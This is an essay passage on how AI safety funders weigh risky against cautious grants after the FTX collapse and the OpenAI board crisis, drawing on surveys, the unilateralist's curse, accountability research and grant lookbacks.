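The three lessons that pass the test are all about better checks, while the lessons about taking less risk are all disputed. This makes sense because whether a risk is worth taking depends on the odds, which people can argue about for years, whereas talking to a few sceptics is worthwhile at almost any odds. So a funder could accept the strongest criticism of all three episodes and still make grants as risky as before.

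After FTX, Karnofsky favored both better checks and less risk-taking. He wanted the community to invest more in identifying bad actors and warning people about them. He also thought it could be good for Open Philanthropy to become more conservative about funding or associating with people who might turn out to be bad actors. When a commenter worried about how widely people might apply that label, Karnofsky answered that he roughly meant anyone likely to harm those around them or to do outsized damage to the community without consulting others. He admitted that the warning signs were debatable.

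The commenter had reason to worry. Suppose 10 people in a community of 1,000 are dangerous, and 8 of them show warning signs, as do 10% of the other 990. A funder that avoids everyone with warning signs will turn away 99 harmless people to avoid 8 dangerous ones. If it investigates all 107 instead, it will spend a lot of staff time but can still fund most of the 99. Many of those 99 would probably have unusual ideas and few credentials.

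The board crisis also taught Karnofsky a lesson about risk, or at least reinforced one. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had become less positive about unusual ways of governing AI companies. He had once liked them partly because so little else in AI safety seemed solid, and because good governance would be hard to undo. Now he saw them as a big risk that could go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. He still thought they were worth experimenting with, but he preferred safety measures that companies could try out without much burden. He could reasonably change his mind about the odds without concluding that paying for a board seat in 2017 was a mistake.

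## How far reputational harm justifies low-variance choices

The kind of backlash Karnofsky came to worry about often hurts people who had no say in the decision that provoked it. A funder who turns down a risky project to spare them may be doing what is best for the field, and isn't acting defensively. Whether funders can fairly use this argument depends on how much the three episodes harmed people who weren't involved.

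### What outsiders noticed

Few Americans have an opinion of effective altruism, because few have heard of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimates that in October 2023 about 16% of adults would claim to have heard of the movement, but only 1–3% seemed to know what it was, roughly the same as in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism, and 81% of those approved of it, but the paper argues that the 22% figure is almost certainly wrong.

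Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and found that only 1–2% genuinely knew of effective altruism, so the movement was still little known after the board crisis. In the same survey, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Among people who did know of effective altruism, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement about 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. But 1–2% of the sample is only 56 to 112 people, and people who follow the news closely may be more critical of any movement.

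National surveys also can't show what happened among the few people who matter most to AI safety, such as officials, AI researchers and wealthy donors. If there are 1,000 such people in the United States, a random sample of 5,600 adults will most likely include none of them. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 round-up, mentions a survey of more educated and better-informed Americans but gives no separate results for them. When a reader asked about AI researchers and the Bay Area technology scene, one of the compilers knew of no plans to survey them. The compilers had heard, and found plausible, that people in policy were unusually spooked by FTX, but one guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's dramas.

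After OpenAI's board removed Altman, people argued again about how much FTX had damaged effective altruism's reputation. One forum commenter searched for articles about effective altruism and OpenAI and found that each of the top results mentioned FTX. Another looked through Twitter posts about the movement and found the first mention of FTX in the 36th. The first commenter argued that most people form no opinion of a group until it affects them, and that when they then look up effective altruism, they find FTX. If that is right, surveys taken in quiet years will understate the damage.

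### What happened to recruitment and donations

FTX did more harm inside the movement. In December 2022, according to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organizations, its leaders or its norms. Over 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction before and after FTX, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one.

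*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reported average satisfaction of 6.99 on a scale from 1 to 10 in late 2022 and 6.77 a year later, a few weeks after the board crisis. The crisis therefore can't have lowered satisfaction by much, unless satisfaction had recovered a good deal between late 2022 and the crisis.

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) looked at what people did as well as what they said. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs the movement's main conferences and supports local groups, has since published figures for 2025 in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) and *CEA is growing again*.

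| Measure | In the year after FTX collapsed | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Lost 153 subscribers a month, after gaining 289 a month before | Growing, with almost 64,000 subscribers by early 2026 |
| Pledges to give away part of one's income | New pledges down about 70% | Pledges at the charity's conferences up 76% on 2024 |
| Donations to EA Funds, a group of four funds | Down 23% in the first nine months of 2023 | Its animal welfare fund raised $9.9 million, almost as much as in the previous three years combined |
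| People taking part in the charity's programs | Moderate declines in 2023 and 2024 | Up 20–25% |

Part of the fall had causes other than reputation. MacAskill's widely publicized book came out in August 2022, so 2023 would have looked weak by comparison anyway. FTX's money had also paid for outreach. Fundraisers quoted in the 2023 round-up thought that by far the biggest effect on donations was that FTX had stopped giving. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about movement-building, but a few others gave more to fill the gap.

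The recovery suggests that most of the damage to recruitment lasted two or three years. The Centre for Effective Altruism has an interest in announcing a recovery, but it also admitted that the movement's damaged reputation still makes some people nervous about working there. One candidate told staff she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her résumé.

### Separating AI safety from effective altruism

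AI safety seems to have suffered much less. The 2023 round-up's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes, as opposed to community building, had hardly suffered, and Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has since grown several times over. People who work on AI safety could also stop using the movement's name. In a community survey in the winter of 2023–24, 31% said they had stopped referring to effective altruism while still promoting its ideas. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology."

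Dropping the effective altruism name gave little protection when the label became a political accusation. In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. Within days the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Its author placed Dario Amodei at the foundation of the movement, although Amodei denies being a member.

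Some of the attackers brought up FTX. A columnist for the conservative site Hot Air headlined his article *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The White House memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried, but it focused more on the movement's unusual beliefs, accusing it of putting "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans". Good Ventures had stopped funding work on shrimp two years earlier, but the memo still used the issue against the movement.

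The administration also had reasons for hostility unrelated to the three episodes. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, lists its fear of falling behind China and concern that slower AI development would bring down the stock market. She describes the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. Investors and companies that would lose money from regulation have a similar motive. One of the movement's harshest critics in the press was a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company. A LessWrong writer who considered the movement's brand toxic blamed FTX, deliberate attacks by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, and the movement's own habit of making people feel guilty.

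Criticism also came from the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) accuses the movement of giving Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. That complaint would still apply if Bankman-Fried had been an honest billionaire.

FTX probably made these attacks easier to write, but the timing suggests it did not cause them. They came almost four years after the collapse and within days of the calls to slow AI down, so a funder that had avoided every failure since 2017 would still have had enemies in 2026.

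The attacks haven't obviously turned the public against AI safety either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. But when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". This is a real loss of access, but the official blamed Amodei's manner, not a failed project.

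### When caution is better for everyone

In the earlier example, a bold grant was worth 20 units of good on average and a safe grant 9, yet a grantmaker who feared blame chose the safe one. Suppose she no longer cares about blame, but each failure of the bold grant hurts other organizations. It fails 80% of the time, so if each failure does them 5 units of harm, the average harm is 4 units and the bold grant is worth 16.

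| Harm to others from each failure | Value of the bold grant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Bold |
| 5 | 16 | Bold |
| 13.75 | 9 | Equal |
| 20 | 4 | Safe |
| 30 | −4 | Safe, and even making no grant beats the bold one |

If a failure of the bold grant would do more than 13.75 units of harm to others, the safe grant is better for everyone taken together, and a grantmaker who picks it for that reason is doing her job. This threshold assumes that a failure of the safe grant harms nobody else. If it did as much harm as a failure of the bold grant, the threshold would be about 15.7 units.

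A harm of 13.75 units is larger than the benefit of a successful safe grant, but it could be hard to notice because it comes to about a quarter of a unit for each of 50 organizations. One organization might lose a good job candidate, and an official might stop answering another's emails. Neither organization would necessarily connect this to someone else's grant.

Most failed grants do no such damage, because nobody outside the field hears about them. If only one failure in 20 becomes a scandal and the rest do no harm, each scandal has to do 275 units of harm for the average per failure to reach 13.75, and 275 units is nearly as much as three successful bold grants produce. FTX may well have done that much harm to effective altruism, but a research project that finds nothing almost certainly wouldn't.

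Harm to others is therefore a good reason to avoid projects that could end in a scandal, but not projects that will probably just fail. Resolution could spend its whole $160 million without a useful result, and groups uninvolved in the grant would lose little except the chance to receive the money themselves. An attempt to remove the head of a famous company is much more likely to hurt bystanders.

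Even Habryka, who thinks funders have become too cautious, accepts that a few mistakes can outweigh many successes. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's announcement of the exits, he wrote that getting some things wrong can easily "flip the sign" of someone's impact. He was talking about Open Philanthropy, which he thought had done a lot of harm despite getting much right.

### The unilateralist's curse

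Harm to bystanders causes a further problem when several funders can each act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each failure of the bold grant really does 30 units of harm to others, so the grant is worth −4 and nobody should make it. Five well-meaning funders consider it separately, and because such estimates are rough, each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the grant would do good.

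The project needs only one funder to say yes. The chance that at least one does is 67%, and with ten funders it would be 89%. The funder who says yes is usually the one who most overestimates the project, and may sincerely believe that the others are timid.

Bostrom and his co-authors argued that people in this position should take into account that others with the same goals have decided not to act. If the five funders required a majority vote, the chance of making the bad grant would fall from 67% to about 6%. A funder who holds back for this reason is treating the others' doubts as evidence and doesn't believe, all things considered, that funding the project is the better option. The decision can look defensive because the funder may still privately rate the project highly.

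The argument depends on a failed project harming people other than its funder. If a failed grant only wastes the funder's money, a field benefits from having several funders who disagree, because one may spot something the others have missed. The argument also depends on several funders being able to back the project. Parts of AI safety have had only one large funder, whose refusal could stop a good project. Lightcone Commons doesn't let donors veto each other's grants, which makes good projects less likely to be lost but harmful ones more likely to be funded.

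Voting also helps only if the funders form their opinions separately. If one funder forms an opinion and four others copy it to protect their reputations, as in the herding model, the vote counts one opinion five times.

### Hits-based giving

The best-known argument against low-variance funding comes from Open Philanthropy, in Karnofsky's 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy's summary describes risky philanthropy as a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the benefit and make up for many failures. A funder therefore sometimes has to back ideas that contradict conventional wisdom and have little clear evidence behind them.

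On the original figures, a funder that made 100 bold grants would expect 80 failures and 2,000 units of good, while one that made 100 safe grants would expect 10 failures and 900 units. To critics who count failures, the second funder would look much better. But a record with very few failures may be a warning sign. A funder that made ten bold grants would have about a four in a million chance of at least nine successes, so a funder with that record almost certainly wasn't making bold grants.

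The argument works best when the most a funder can lose is the money. A venture capitalist whose start-up goes bankrupt loses only the investment, but a failed grant can leave the world worse off than if nobody had made it. If each failure does 5 units of harm to others, the 100 bold grants still produce 1,600 units and the safe ones no more than 900. At 20 units of harm per failure, the bold grants produce only 400. Hits-based giving is therefore compatible with concern for bystanders, because a funder could accept a very high rate of failures that lose only money and still refuse projects whose failure would hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The Open Philanthropy summary allows for something like this, since it includes both pursuing bold ideas and remembering how easy it is to be wrong.

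Successes can also help other organizations. Habryka claims that strange ideas first drew in donors such as Tallinn and Buterin, and a funder that counts only the harm to others will miss this kind of benefit. Suppose each failed bold grant does 20 units of harm to others, which would normally make the safe grant better. If each success also attracted new donors and researchers worth 25 units, the two grants would be equal again, and with any larger benefit the bold one would be better. Controversial work could attract supporters even when it fails. But Habryka's examples include only donors who were attracted, and nobody knows how many wealthy people were put off by the same ideas.

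### How much time is left

The benefits of a good reputation take time to accumulate. Suppose a scandal does the field 2 units of harm a year for eight years, or 16 in total. That is above the break-even point of 13.75, so caution is the better choice. If transformative AI arrives in four years and the field's work matters little afterwards, the same scandal does 8 units of harm, and the bold grant is better.

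Caution also takes time. A funder that spends a year checking how a project might look has lost a quarter of those four years, and the people who wanted to do the work may have taken other jobs. In 2023 a funder could assume that an unusual proposal would still be there once attention to FTX had faded. Staff at Coefficient Giving who now expect transformative AI within a few years can't assume that.

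But short timelines can also make a scandal more harmful. If governments will settle the most important rules for AI in the next four years, safety advocates need officials to trust them during those years. A scandal that does 5 units of harm a year for four years does 20 units in total, which again favors the cautious choice. So the prospect of transformative AI is a strong reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't settle how much risk to take with the field's reputation. A technical research group that never deals with officials has much less to lose from a scandal than a policy group whose work depends on their trust.

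### Whose judgement to trust

People on both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much of the blame funders expect reflects real harm to others. If all the blame in the original example reflected such harm, the safe grant would be slightly better for the world, and the grantmaker's fear would have led her to the right choice. If only half of it did, the bold grant would be worth 14 units and the safe one 8.75.

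As before, a funder who passes up an outstanding project is right to choose the safe grant only if more than about 96% of the blame would match real harm, but about a quarter is enough if the project was only slightly better. Reputational harm is therefore a weak defence in the first case and quite a good one in the second.

Blame and harm don't always occur together. The political adviser who wrote the 2026 memo attacked effective altruism for its concern for shrimp, which had not harmed anyone's AI safety work. The loss of recruits in 2023 did harm local groups, but few outsiders would have thought to blame a funder for it.

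Nobody is ideally placed to distinguish blame from harm to the field. A grantmaker feels the blame directly and can easily mistake it for the harm. Moskovitz was even more exposed to blame, because he felt responsible for whatever his money did and critics wrote to him in private. Organizations that might suffer from someone else's failure know more about the job candidates and meetings they have lost. But they benefit when other people are careful and lose nothing when a good project goes unfunded. That gives them reason to exaggerate the danger, while applicants have reason to understate it.

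Policy groups probably have the most useful evidence. They could count how many officials stopped meeting them after November 2022 and after November 2023, and ask some of those officials why. No group seems to have published such a count, so a funder who rejects a project to protect the field's reputation is relying mostly on anecdotes.

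## How to learn from a failure without encouraging defensive choices

A funder that relies on anecdotes will probably learn most from the disasters everyone remembers. Scott Alexander warned against this in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, an essay from January 2024, two months after the board crisis. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement and admitted to feeling defensive about its two scandals. He listed the lessons that people had drawn from each:

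| After FTX | After the board crisis |
|---|---|
| Speak up quickly about a deceptive chief executive, even without proof | Never accuse a chief executive without proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Strong boards are dangerous |
| In a scandal, say nothing until a good lawyer agrees | In a scandal, give your side at once |
| Do what is right and stop calculating | Learn corporate politics, or you will lose |

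Alexander agreed that the movement had made mistakes both times. But he thought people learn from many cases how many warning signs justify an accusation. If they learn as much as they can from a single case, they will make the opposite mistake next time, and then the first one again.

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the same problem in American intelligence. Critics blamed the agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001, then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Such blame may change how readily an agency raises the alarm without making it any better at recognizing threats.

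Suppose 10 of a charity's 100 possible donors are crooks. If the charity rejects anyone with at least two warning signs, it avoids 5 crooks and loses 10 honest donors. After a scandal, it rejects anyone with at least one warning sign, which avoids 8 crooks but loses 35 honest donors. When money runs short, it goes back to the old rule. It would do better to investigate donors more carefully, so that it could avoid 8 crooks and still lose only 10 honest donors.

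Tetlock and Mellers also expected this kind of blame to make agencies hide their track records to keep critics from second-guessing them. Moskovitz's decision to explain himself less is an example.

### How much one case should change

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Alexander's general point but called this part of the essay an annoying caricature of what critics said. That seems partly right, because most of the lessons in the table conflict only when stated this briefly. Someone can ask questions about a chief executive at the first warning sign and still wait for proof before removing him. Someone who may face criminal charges has good reason to keep quiet, but directors who have just dismissed a popular boss owe the staff an explanation. The best-supported lessons of the two episodes don't conflict, because both call for better checks.

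Another reader pointed out that Alexander had done the arithmetic for pandemics but not for the scandal he felt defensive about. In his pandemic example, someone thinks the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic in a given decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10%, which makes the overall chance about 21%. Learning that COVID came from a laboratory should raise that estimate to 27.5%, and learning that it didn't should lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban the research at 27.5% would probably also ban it at 20%, so COVID's origin should not affect policy much.

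How much a new failure should change an estimate depends on how much experience the estimate is based on. Suppose three observers each think that 5% of relationships with major donors end in disaster, and then one more does.

| Basis for the 5% | New estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 disasters in 100 cases | 6 in 101, or 5.9% |
| 1 disaster in 20 cases | 2 in 21, or 9.5% |
| A guess, worth about as much as 2 cases | 1.1 in 3, or 37% |

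If all three would start vetting donors once the risk passed 8%, the first would carry on as before and the other two would change their policy, and none of them would be making a mistake.

It's unclear which of these observers the AI safety community resembled in 2022. It had dealt with only a few billionaires, which puts it near the bottom of the table, but it could also have considered large donors to other causes or other people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. One of Alexander's readers objected that the essay assumes people start with a reasonable estimate, which they probably don't have if they've never thought about the danger.

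A large update also makes sense when a disaster exposes a fault that was there all along. Alexander allowed for this, and one reader gave an example. A shop owner estimates from an evening stock check that theft costs $200 a day, then learns that someone took $500 of goods without the check registering it. This one theft shows that the check doesn't work and that losses could be far higher than the owner thought.

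FTX exposed a similar gap in the vetting of major donors. Suppose someone had been 90% sure that somebody was vetting these donors, and expected 1% of them to end in disaster if so and 30% if not. Their overall estimate would have been 3.9%. After one disaster, they should be 77% sure that nobody was vetting donors, and expect about 23% of them to end in disaster. They would learn more by asking who had been doing the vetting than they did from the collapse, and they could have asked before it happened.

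*Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes between treating a rare event as one more case in a frequency and treating it as a chance to understand how something works. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, reviewed ways for organizations to learn from very few cases, including by getting more out of a single one. But people rarely do this well. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, the uncertainty that follows a rare event leads to wishful thinking, "cautious action, and playing to audiences".

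Alexander also thought dramatic events help people act together. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse before the accusations against the producer Harvey Weinstein, but the scandal convinced them that others would support a campaign against it. FTX may have likewise convinced people who already wanted better protection for whistleblowers that others would support them. A funder can therefore be right to adopt a reform just after a scandal, even if the scandal adds little to the argument for the reform.

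### Judging how people decide

One way to avoid outcome bias is to judge grantmakers by how they made a decision and ignore how it turned out. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999, and *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) summarizes the mixed results. In some experiments, people who had to answer to others estimated probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their views. In others, they became more defensive, avoided risk or put more money into failing projects.

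Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Public criticism of a failed grant meets almost none of these conditions.

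In most laboratory studies, process accountability works better than outcome accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that it made people better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without explaining how to get one.

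Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that these results carry over to real organizations. The people in the experiments usually didn't know what the researchers considered a good process, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. Employees generally know what their managers want to see and can supply it, even if the approved procedure is poor. The researchers may also have treated the process groups more respectfully, often by interviewing them about their reasoning, while some outcome groups only received a bonus for good results. The paper also cites an experiment in which outcome accountability worked better on tasks that required people to weigh a situation as a whole, which is closer to what a grantmaker does.

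A ten-month forecasting tournament in 2014–15 compared people held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both. It had 1,850 participants and 137 questions about world politics. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the accuracy group's combined forecasts scored 0.28, the process group's scored 0.33, and those of the group accountable for both scored 0.30. The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew over time, but the process group's written explanations were more useful to other forecasters.

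This may partly reflect how the organizers scored people's process. Half of the score came from activity, such as how many links people included in their explanations and how many news stories they clicked on. A foundation would be doing the same if it scored a grantmaker on how many experts she called, even if they all already agreed with her.

People can cheat on results too. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year. They moved shipments from one year to another and paid for services before receiving them, which made profits look steadier but cost the company money.

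The tournament also gave people accuracy scores about three times a month, whereas a grantmaker who backs a new approach to AI safety may wait ten years for a result. Holding grantmakers accountable for outcomes is therefore reasonable for their short-term predictions, but not for a single large grant. Before making a large grant, a conversation with sceptical colleagues would probably be better than a checklist.

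### Whether staff believe they are safe

None of this will help if grantmakers expect a manager to ignore it when something goes wrong. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) asked 315 managers in a large organization how likely they were to make a defensive choice in imaginary situations at work. Their answers depended on psychological safety, meaning that people can take risks and speak up without blame, and on whether the boss was honest and consistent.

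Tran, Nandula and colleagues, in *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, report that neither psychological safety nor an honest boss had a significant effect overall on how often managers chose defensively. But the boss's honesty made a difference when managers didn't feel safe. About 18% chose defensively when they had neither safety nor an honest boss, compared with 12% when they had only the honest boss. A grantmaker in a nervous organization might therefore still take risks for a manager she trusts. However, the managers in the study were only imagining these situations, so their choices had no real consequences for them.

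Artinger and colleagues estimated that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual revenue, but that figure depends on whether one believes what the managers said about themselves or about their colleagues. The managers said that 20% of their own most important decisions were defensive but put their colleagues' share at 34%. They thought a defensive choice was worth about 70% of the best one, which implies a loss of about 6% using their own share and about 10% using their colleagues'.

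### Writing things down beforehand

If a grantmaker records the odds before a grant begins, nobody can later claim that she thought it was certain to work. Open Philanthropy's staff have often done this. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of their predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score and staff had marked 743 as true or false. Their average score was 0.217, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% would earn 0.25. They were fairly well calibrated except when they called something more than 90% likely. Those predictions came true only slightly more than half the time, but only eight of them had been scored.

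Staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, and would have had to spend much longer on each to become more accurate. They also scored their own predictions, and could have been generous when the result was unclear.

Forecasting can favour grants whose results are easy to predict and check. About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. A grantmaker can predict whether an institute will hire three people by June, but would struggle to make a checkable prediction about whether its theory will matter in 2036. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many old forecasts covering ten years or more were too vague to score. If managers used forecasting scores to decide promotions, staff would have reason to choose grants with countable milestones. A forum commenter suggested that staff might also exaggerate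 a grant's chances to get it approved.

Even charities with measurable results have trouble with this. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts, 198 of which had results. GiveWell found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing. It also could not check some forecasts when they came due because it had not finished the analysis they depended on.

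Publishing the reasons for a grant lets outsiders criticize the decision before they know the result, as critics of the OpenAI grant did in 2017. It also gives them material to use against the funder for years. This is the main drawback of publishing besides the staff time required, and it mostly affects funders who are candid.

Published reasons may also shift towards what readers want to hear. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested whether people who know their audience's views take the easy option of conforming to them. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which having to answer to others could lead real advertising staff to emphasize socially acceptable information over the most accurate.

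Outside evaluators can add to the pressure to make defensive choices. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) credits GiveWell with progress on "transparency and legibility" but finds that it could still improve how it justifies subjective inputs. That is fair advice for an organization that asks the public for money, but it would give a funder that wanted a good evaluation a reason to avoid grants that depended on a hunch.

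A grantmaker could instead explain a proposal privately to two or three people she respects but whose opinions she can't predict, then publish her reasons after the decision. Coefficient Giving's communications staff already advise grantmakers on the risks of possible grants. That advice is useful but would not be enough by itself, because a grantmaker can easily guess what a communications team will worry about.

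A premortem is another way to find problems early. Before making a decision, people spend perhaps an hour imagining that it has gone badly and writing down the likely reasons. If OpenAI's directors had imagined Altman returning within a week, they might have thought of a staff revolt and prepared a fuller explanation. But a group that imagines only failure will produce a longer and more alarming list for a bold grant than for a safe one. To compare them fairly, the group should also imagine looking back in five years at a safe grant that achieved almost nothing, and at the bold one it turned down.

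### Reviewing successes and whole portfolios

GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) reviews a success and a disappointment together, whereas funders usually investigate grants that went wrong. A $17 million grant for vaccination incentives in Nigeria averted about 7,900 deaths, more than the 4,300 expected. Part of a grant for vitamin A supplements will avert about 450 deaths, fewer than the 2,200 expected.

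If GiveWell had reviewed only the second grant, it might have decided that its estimates were too optimistic. Together, the two reviews suggest that the estimates could be wrong in either direction. The successful grant was also partly lucky, since a fall in Nigeria's currency helped lower costs. Both reviews found that GiveWell had not talked enough to local officials and experts. A funder that investigates only failures could easily miss a mistake like that in a successful grant.

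GiveWell soon found an error in its own review. It had estimated that all of its funding for the vaccination program, about $120 million, had averted or would avert 27,000 deaths, then raised this to 45,000. It also decided that including unspent money was misleading, so it limited the review to the first grant. These reviews take a lot of staff time. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), GiveWell had not always done them as well as it would have liked, and could do more only once its team had grown.

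Reviews of past grants favour those with countable results. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes a grant of about $65 million for chlorine dispensers. Only about a third as many people used them as GiveWell had expected, and it did not renew the grant. A $13 million program to advise Tanzania's government was harder to judge. The share of clinics that stocked a pneumonia medicine rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government had already been working on this. Much AI policy work is hard to judge for the same reason, since an official who adopts a safety rule might have done so without the grantee's advice.

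In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander reviews the successes and failures among his small grants to people with unusual projects. Many grantees had not replied, some because his request went to spam. *Mo Putera's Quick takes* quotes one disappointing lesson from the review, that grants to "legibly-credentialled people" usually did better than bets on small start-ups. Manifold, a start-up, was one of the exceptions.

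If a review finds that projects run by people with credentials did better after one to three years, a grantmaker who then backs more such people may be following the evidence. This is a reason to doubt that choices that are easy to justify are usually timid. But one to three years is a short time for an unusual idea to succeed, and people with credentials may have found it easier to raise money from others, which would also have helped their projects.

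Critics could also judge all of a funder's grants together, which would protect a grantmaker from blame for one unlucky result. If she made 50 bold grants and gave each a 20% chance of success, she should expect about 10 successes. If her estimates were right and the grants were independent, the chance of two or fewer successes would be about 1 in 800, so a result that poor would be good evidence that she had been too optimistic. With only five such grants, the chance that all of them fail would be 33%, so five failures would be weak evidence of poor judgement.

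Judging grants together works best when their results can be added up. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* reports that ten grants to groups that raise money for effective charities brought in a total of about $14 million, with a return of roughly five to one after adjustments. AI safety has no similar unit. A funder might be tempted to count research papers or trained staff instead, and then support whatever produced the most of them. Judging grants together can also hide a careless one.

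### More funders, and donors who still get the blame

A writer in *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a 2026 discussion of global health, argued that a field needs both large funders and small experimental ones. Finding a new direction may take thousands of attempts, most of which will fail. A small funder can also back something that would embarrass a larger one.

But small funders have less time and expertise. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Alexander says he passed on several AI alignment proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them, and suggested that the applicants try a grants program at OpenAI. If small funders save time by relying on credentials and connections, adding more of them might only produce more grants to the same kinds of people, unless some of the new funders know people and subjects that the others don't. Adding funders would also worsen the unilateralist's curse,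 because a harmful project needs only one funder to approve it.

An independent intermediary might not protect the original donor from blame. Moskovitz's team had warned him of this, and the blame he got over Boudin suggests they were right. Forecasts and written reasons can help a grantmaker explain a failure to her manager, but someone who reads that a billionaire paid for something foolish is unlikely to look up the odds she recorded.

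Moskovitz's experience is only one case, and an intermediary could still save a donor time. A donor who gave it the money permanently could truthfully tell people who wrote to him that he had no power over its decisions, though some would still blame him for setting it up.

A donor who expected some blame anyway could decide in advance how much to accept. For example, he could let staff spend 5% of the budget on projects he might find embarrassing, without asking him about each one. On an annual budget of $1 billion, that would be $50 million. Staff might still avoid the oddest proposals if they thought he would resent funding them, so he would have to keep the allowance unchanged even after a grant he hated.
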